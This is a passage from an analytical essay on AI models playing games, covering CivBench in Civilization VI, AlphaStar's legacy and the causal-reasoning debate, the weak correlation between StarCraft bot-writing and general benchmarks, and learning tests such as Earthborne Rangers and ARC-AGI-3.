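In the unrelated CivBench for Civilization VI, the model controls everything, down to the movement of each unit. Liam Wilkinson built the first version while working at 10 Downing Street, the British prime minister's office. Wilkinson (2026) explains in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* that he had previously tested models with multiple-choice questions about government. GPT-5 answered more than 99 percent correctly, but this didn't show whether it could keep to a plan over hundreds of decisions.

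Of the benchmark's 76 tools, 27 retrieve information. The others perform actions such as moving units, setting production, negotiating and ending the turn. Ordinary software turns the game's data into text, without a second language model. A request for an overview returns a few lines on money, research and cities. To learn of nearby enemy soldiers, the model has to request a list of its own units, which also shows the targets they can attack.

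A human player notices movement on the map, changes in the scores and pop-up messages without looking for them, but the model receives only the results of its queries. Wilkinson calls this the "sensorium effect", after an old word for all of an organism's senses.

In one of his games, an agent was winning at the midpoint, with strong trade, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about a hundred turns. A civilization wins a cultural victory by attracting enough foreign tourists. By the time the agent recognized the danger, it had no peaceful way to stop France, and the tools it tried to use in response also failed. On turn 305 it destroyed the French city of Toulouse with two nuclear weapons. France still won the game, but not through a cultural victory.

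The agent's main failure was not noticing France's progress while it could still respond peacefully. Using nuclear weapons was not in itself a mistake, since they are a normal part of the game. The broken tools make it harder to say how much of the defeat was the model's fault. Wilkinson describes a similar failure in another game, in which France spread Catholicism for 76 turns while the agent, playing as India, concentrated on science. The agent had tools for tracking religion and instructions to use them.

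Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) measured how common such failures were. They included 23 games that had complete records, used the same version of the software, and ran to the end or the turn limit. All the models received the same strategy guide of more than 200 lines. In 19 games, the built-in opponents played at Prince, the standard difficulty level, which gives them no bonuses. The other four games were at King, one level harder, and allowed only a military victory.

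| Model | Won at Prince | Won at King | Defeats with no late check on rivals | Commitments carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 6 | – | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 of 1 | – | 0 of 1 | – |

All three wins were science victories. With so few games, the differences between models could easily be luck. Even a player as good as its opponents loses most games against several rivals, so losing 20 of 23 games doesn't prove that the models were worse than the built-in AI. Andrews and colleagues didn't test human players or a simple scripted program with the same 76 tools, so it is unclear how well anyone could play with them. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, before GPT-6 Astra, which led the StarCraft tests.

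To measure whether a model checks what it needs to know, Andrews and colleagues calculated a monitoring rate:

monitoring rate = calls that check the overall situation / all calls except routine ones, such as ending the turn

The rate was between 1 and 2.1 percent for every model. A higher rate isn't always better, since checking takes time and attention. But the models checked every player's progress toward victory only every 30 to 75 turns, though the guide advised doing so every 20.

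In all 20 defeats, such a check would have revealed, at least 20 turns before the end, that a rival was threatening to win. In eight of them, the model didn't check during the last 20 turns. In the other 12, it checked at least once and still lost, so better monitoring might not have been enough.

The second measure is whether models do what they say they will do. Every turn, the model wrote a diary entry with plans for the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. Andrews and colleagues then looked at the following ten turns:

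share carried out = (commitments completed + ½ × commitments partly completed) / all commitments

If a model completes five of ten commitments and partly completes two more, its share is 60 percent. The overall share was 57.7 percent, and it rose only to 63.4 percent when the researchers allowed 20 turns. They used another language model to judge the 142 commitments in the sample. One researcher independently judged 100 commitments and agreed with the judging model on 92.

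This measure can't distinguish a forgotten plan from one that the model sensibly dropped because the situation had changed. Opus carried out the smallest share of its commitments but achieved two of the three victories, so keeping to a plan may not have decided these games.

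## Does skill at these games go with general ability?

AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II but could do nothing else. GPT-6 Astra has helped solve open problems in mathematics but plays Brood War like a beginner. Both facts are relevant to whether winning a hard game shows general intelligence. Whether AlphaStar's methods proved useful elsewhere is a separate question.

### What became of AlphaStar's methods

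In 2019 DeepMind hoped that AlphaStar's methods would work outside games. In its January announcement, it mentioned weather prediction, climate modelling and language understanding, which also involve predictions over long sequences of data. In the *Nature* paper, it added personal assistants, self-driving cars and robots, which have to act in real time on incomplete information.

There seems to be no public record of AlphaStar's league or learning rules leading to an advance in any of these fields. DeepMind later built a successful weather program, GraphCast, but it learned from decades of weather records rather than from self-play.

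AlphaStar's training most closely resembles that of language models. AI companies first train a language model to imitate human text and then improve it with reinforcement learning, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original network. AlphaStar's training had the same two stages and the same kind of penalty. But OpenAI had published such a penalty for language models in September 2019, a month before the *Nature* paper appeared. AlphaStar also borrowed the transformer from language research, where Google researchers had introduced it for translation in 2017.

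Some of the people who worked on AlphaStar moved on to general models. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, became a technical lead of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Igor Babuschkin, another leading author, helped found xAI in 2023. They presumably brought what they had learned about running huge training projects, though they might have learned the same from a project unrelated to games.

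In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis makes a broader case for game research. He says current AI methods suit problems with an enormous number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Go has all three, and so does predicting the shape of a protein, which could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways. AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those. Hassabis says DeepMind's AlphaFold similarly learned to narrow down the possible shapes of proteins, then predicted the structures of 200 million proteins.

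StarCraft fits the description too, but AlphaFold supports the case for game research in general better than the case for AlphaStar. AlphaFold had no opponent to play and learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had already worked out, so it shares a general approach with AlphaGo but not a training method.

Even StarCraft professionals seem to have learned little from AlphaStar. It built more workers than usual, apparently to have spares after an enemy raid, and in early 2019 players debated whether to copy it. By the end of 2020, after about a thousand games had been played in the main Korean league, one follower of the league knew of no professional who built extra workers for that reason. By contrast, the backgammon program TD-Gammon changed how experts opened the game.

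### The argument about causal reasoning

Soon after DeepMind published the ladder results in 2019, a critic argued in an online essay that AlphaStar was a major advance for reinforcement learning but not for general intelligence, because it had no causal reasoning. Someone who reasons causally can work out what an action would lead to, and why, without trying it.

Much of the evidence came from how AlphaStar handled its buildings. In one replay, it had trapped its own Terran units behind its factories. Terran factories can fly, so a person would have lifted one out of the way. AlphaStar instead destroyed a building, then began rebuilding it before the units could leave. DeepMind tested this version partway through training, but it was already in the top 0.5 percent of players.

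The critic thought such mistakes followed from how AlphaStar had learned. A person can imagine a Zergling running at a row of buildings and see that a complete wall would stop it. A program that learns by trial and error can't work this out in advance. Half a wall uses up minerals and stops nothing, so the program gets no reward for building part of one. It has to complete a wall by chance, or copy one from a person, and then win more often as a result. With enough games, training might produce a program that acts as if it had reasoned about every move and countermove. But this would be extremely expensive, and the program would still be unable to handle situations its training hadn't covered.

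One commenter replied with the example of AlphaGo Zero, whose network can play Go at a professional level without any search and chooses good moves in positions that never came up in its training. If that isn't reasoning, the commenter argued, it is hard to say what is missing. On this view, causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could find if the network were large enough. AlphaStar used only 55 million parameters when it played, and the commenter guessed that matching a person would take between a trillion and a quadrillion.

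Others objected that AlphaGo Zero had learned from a search through possible moves, which is impractical in StarCraft because there are too many actions and so much is hidden. The first commenter thought that the search had mainly made learning faster and more stable, perhaps by a factor of ten. Another reader argued in AlphaStar's favour that the real world has even more possible states than StarCraft, so getting reinforcement learning to work in such a large space was itself progress toward general intelligence.

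About a year later, the critic made the same objection to GPT-3, an early language model, so later language models are a fair test of that objection. They have done well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the test requires a program to "efficiently synthesize causal world models" and concludes that Astra "clears this bar". ARC Prize is the organization behind Chollet's puzzles, so it had no obvious reason to overstate a language model's performance.

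Astra's notes on these games support the conclusion. It invented a shorthand for recording where objects were, how they affected each other and what it planned to do next. In another test, where it could run code, it played a maze game with moving guards. It wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This is very close to what the critic said AlphaStar couldn't do.

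The critic's doubts about known methods therefore look wrong, at least for small worlds with fixed rules. The reply about larger networks has held up better, but language models differ from AlphaStar in more than size. They learn from human writing, which is full of explanations of causes, and they reason at length before acting. Any of these differences could be the important one.

The argument about vast state spaces is harder to settle. A general intelligence has to handle them, but AlphaStar's ability to do so never extended beyond StarCraft, and the games in which Astra showed causal reasoning have far smaller state spaces.

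The critic's description of AlphaStar itself still seems fair. The critic watched its games against Serral at BlizzCon and described the one it lost. AlphaStar played Terran and built units suited to stopping an early attack. It kept building them while Serral's stronger late-game army destroyed them, until it lost.

### Good at one and bad at the other

Researchers who study brain damage look for double dissociations, such as one patient who speaks fluently but understands little and another who understands well but can hardly speak. The pair shows that neither ability depends entirely on the other. AI now has a similar pair of cases.

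AlphaStar is one of them, and general language models are the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. Yet neither model rose above beginner level in Swerdlow's Brood War matches.

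This rules out the claim that mastering StarCraft is enough to show general intelligence. AlphaStar's design had already ruled it out, because the network could produce only StarCraft orders and had no way to answer a question or move a chess piece.

We also can't infer that a program will be good at StarCraft, a game that teenagers play well, because it has proved a famous conjecture. The inference would be reasonable for a person, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But machines evidently have no single ability that determines how well they do everything.

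The language models are a less clear case than AlphaStar because their slowness partly explains why they played badly. A faster model or a better harness might close some of the gap in Brood War.

A double dissociation is also compatible with a strong correlation. Height and weight are correlated even though some short people weigh more than some tall people. Researchers have to compare many models to find out whether those with more general ability are usually better at StarCraft.

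### StarCraft scores and other benchmarks

McPheeters made such a comparison in October 2026 with the nine models in the second version of StarSkirmish, in which models write Brood War bots. He compared their ranking with the one from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several widely used benchmarks. The Spearman correlation, a measure of how similar two rankings are, was only 0.26. If there are no ties, the formula is:

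ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite ones give −1. With nine models, the formula becomes 1 − Σd²/120. If the rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring models, the result would be 0.98. A model that came first in one ranking and last in the other would by itself lower the result by more than 0.5.

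Nine models are too few to conclude much from. The standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about −0.5 to 0.8, from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. If there were no relationship, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.26 or more about a quarter of the time.

Astra was the best model at writing StarCraft bots but only tied for fourth on the index. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full were near the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0, another widely reported benchmark, but near the bottom of StarSkirmish. Scores on the first version of StarSkirmish had followed Terminal-Bench closely. It is unclear why this changed, because the two versions differ in so many other ways.

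StarSkirmish scores still correlated with scores on two less prominent tests. One uses programming olympiad problems. The other, WeirdML, uses unusual machine-learning tasks and had scores for only seven of the nine models. McPheeters suggests that companies may tune their models for the most popular benchmarks, while less popular ones continue to measure skill at difficult coding. But the olympiad test and StarSkirmish both require programs in C++, so they may simply reward the same skill.

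Two other features of the comparison probably lowered the correlation. A model's five bots could differ a great deal, and such random variation weakens any correlation. The models were also all in use in the same month. Adding some from 2023 would almost certainly raise the correlation, because newer models are better at nearly everything. That would show that models have improved over time, but not that StarCraft is an especially good guide to general ability.

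### Learning a board game by playing it

Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and StarCraft results provide little evidence of that. In their 2026 conversation, Hassabis said that language models couldn't even "learn a new game". The research group Epoch AI tested this claim with Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness.

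The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play. The player has 21 objectives to find and complete, and builds a deck of 24 cards before starting. Most setbacks cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A good player therefore deals with threats first, losing few cards, and then goes after objectives.

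Models play the same five days repeatedly, and only the last few attempts count. They get the rules and can take notes. The network doesn't change, so a model can keep what it learns only in its notes or in the summaries that replace its older records when those get too long.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported that models showed almost no improvement, even over 30 attempts. They completed far fewer objectives than an expert, who could complete 20 of the 21. The models accumulated 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play, so their day lasted fewer than eight rounds and the expert's about 15. They also kept using similar decks, although the choice of deck could double the highest possible score. A guide with an experienced player's advice helped them complete only two to three and a half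 more objectives.

GPT-6 Astra did far better that September. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the page on one of the benchmark's designers. It did this by exploiting one very powerful card that let it avoid most of the problems of fatigue and travel, a trick the best human player had also found. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not the discovery of one trick.

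In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI now measures learning by subtracting the number of objectives a model completes when given two attempts from the number it completes when given ten. In both cases, the better of the last two attempts counts. In July, learning scores were around zero or below. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a learning score of five in one version of the test, and other leading models had scores of two or three.

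In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes three models released in November, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, as the first to improve substantially over ten attempts. The July finding therefore held for about five months.

The comparison with people comes from 13 players who completed Epoch AI's study in July and August. The researchers measured their learning by subtracting the score on the first two attempts from the score on the last two. The players knew that their first attempts didn't count, so they may have tried less hard on them, which would exaggerate their learning. If so, the models are even closer to people than the comparison suggests.

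It is less clear why the models improved. They may have become better at learning in general, and Epoch AI reports that stronger models take better notes. But in July the group pointed out that companies could probably raise scores by training models on this game and similar ones. The benchmark has been public since then, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they have done so. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, thought the rules for notes and summaries held the models back. If so, the scores understate what the models can learn.

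Epoch AI also tested models on Slay the Spire, a video game in which players fight their way up a tower while improving a deck of cards. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 percent of the time at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, they won up to 20 percent of the time, according to Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* These results are weaker evidence of learning than those from the board game, because players have written a lot about Slay the Spire and the models have probably read some of it.

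A specialized program can do much better. *Amber Eye*, by the programmer 8e9f, describes one that started with almost no knowledge of Slay the Spire and trained on a desktop computer for about a month. It played 13.8 million games, using methods similar to AlphaZero's, and then won 90 of 100 games as one of the game's characters at a very high difficulty level. Epoch AI may not have used exactly the same setting, but the contrast resembles the one in StarCraft. The specialized program wins more often, while the general models can also do many other things and didn't need millions of games to reach their level.

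### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of learning. Each game is a small, turn-based puzzle, and the player has to discover both the controls and the goal. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public before release, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize scores models mainly on unpublished games. The score also depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a program can't do well by trying everything.

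ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1 percent in May 2026. By November, the best score was 100 percent. The most recent standard scores in the table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The other figures come from several ARC Prize pages, including *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results*.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Company's own memory features |
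|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long records. OpenAI reported in July that these two changes had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. Some of the low scores from earlier in the year may therefore have come from models losing track of what they had already worked out.

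Astra's efficiency matters more than its final score under Chollet's definition. With the memory features, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games. However, Astra was far more expensive than the human testers. Its best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid the testers roughly $13 per game.

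Many cheaper models lack this ability. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on the original ARC puzzles but only 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 percent on the original puzzles and 5.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Success on the original puzzles was therefore a poor predictor of whether a model could work out an unfamiliar game.

These results make Astra's poor play at Brood War more informative, because they show that a model can learn a simple new game with fewer actions than most people and still be a beginner at StarCraft. StarCraft also requires it to act quickly, control many units and respond to an opponent who changes plans. ARC-AGI-3 tests none of this, because its games wait for each move and always respond in the same way to the same actions. ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it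 doesn't claim that Astra has it. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's next test is due in early 2027 and will require models to come up with new ideas.
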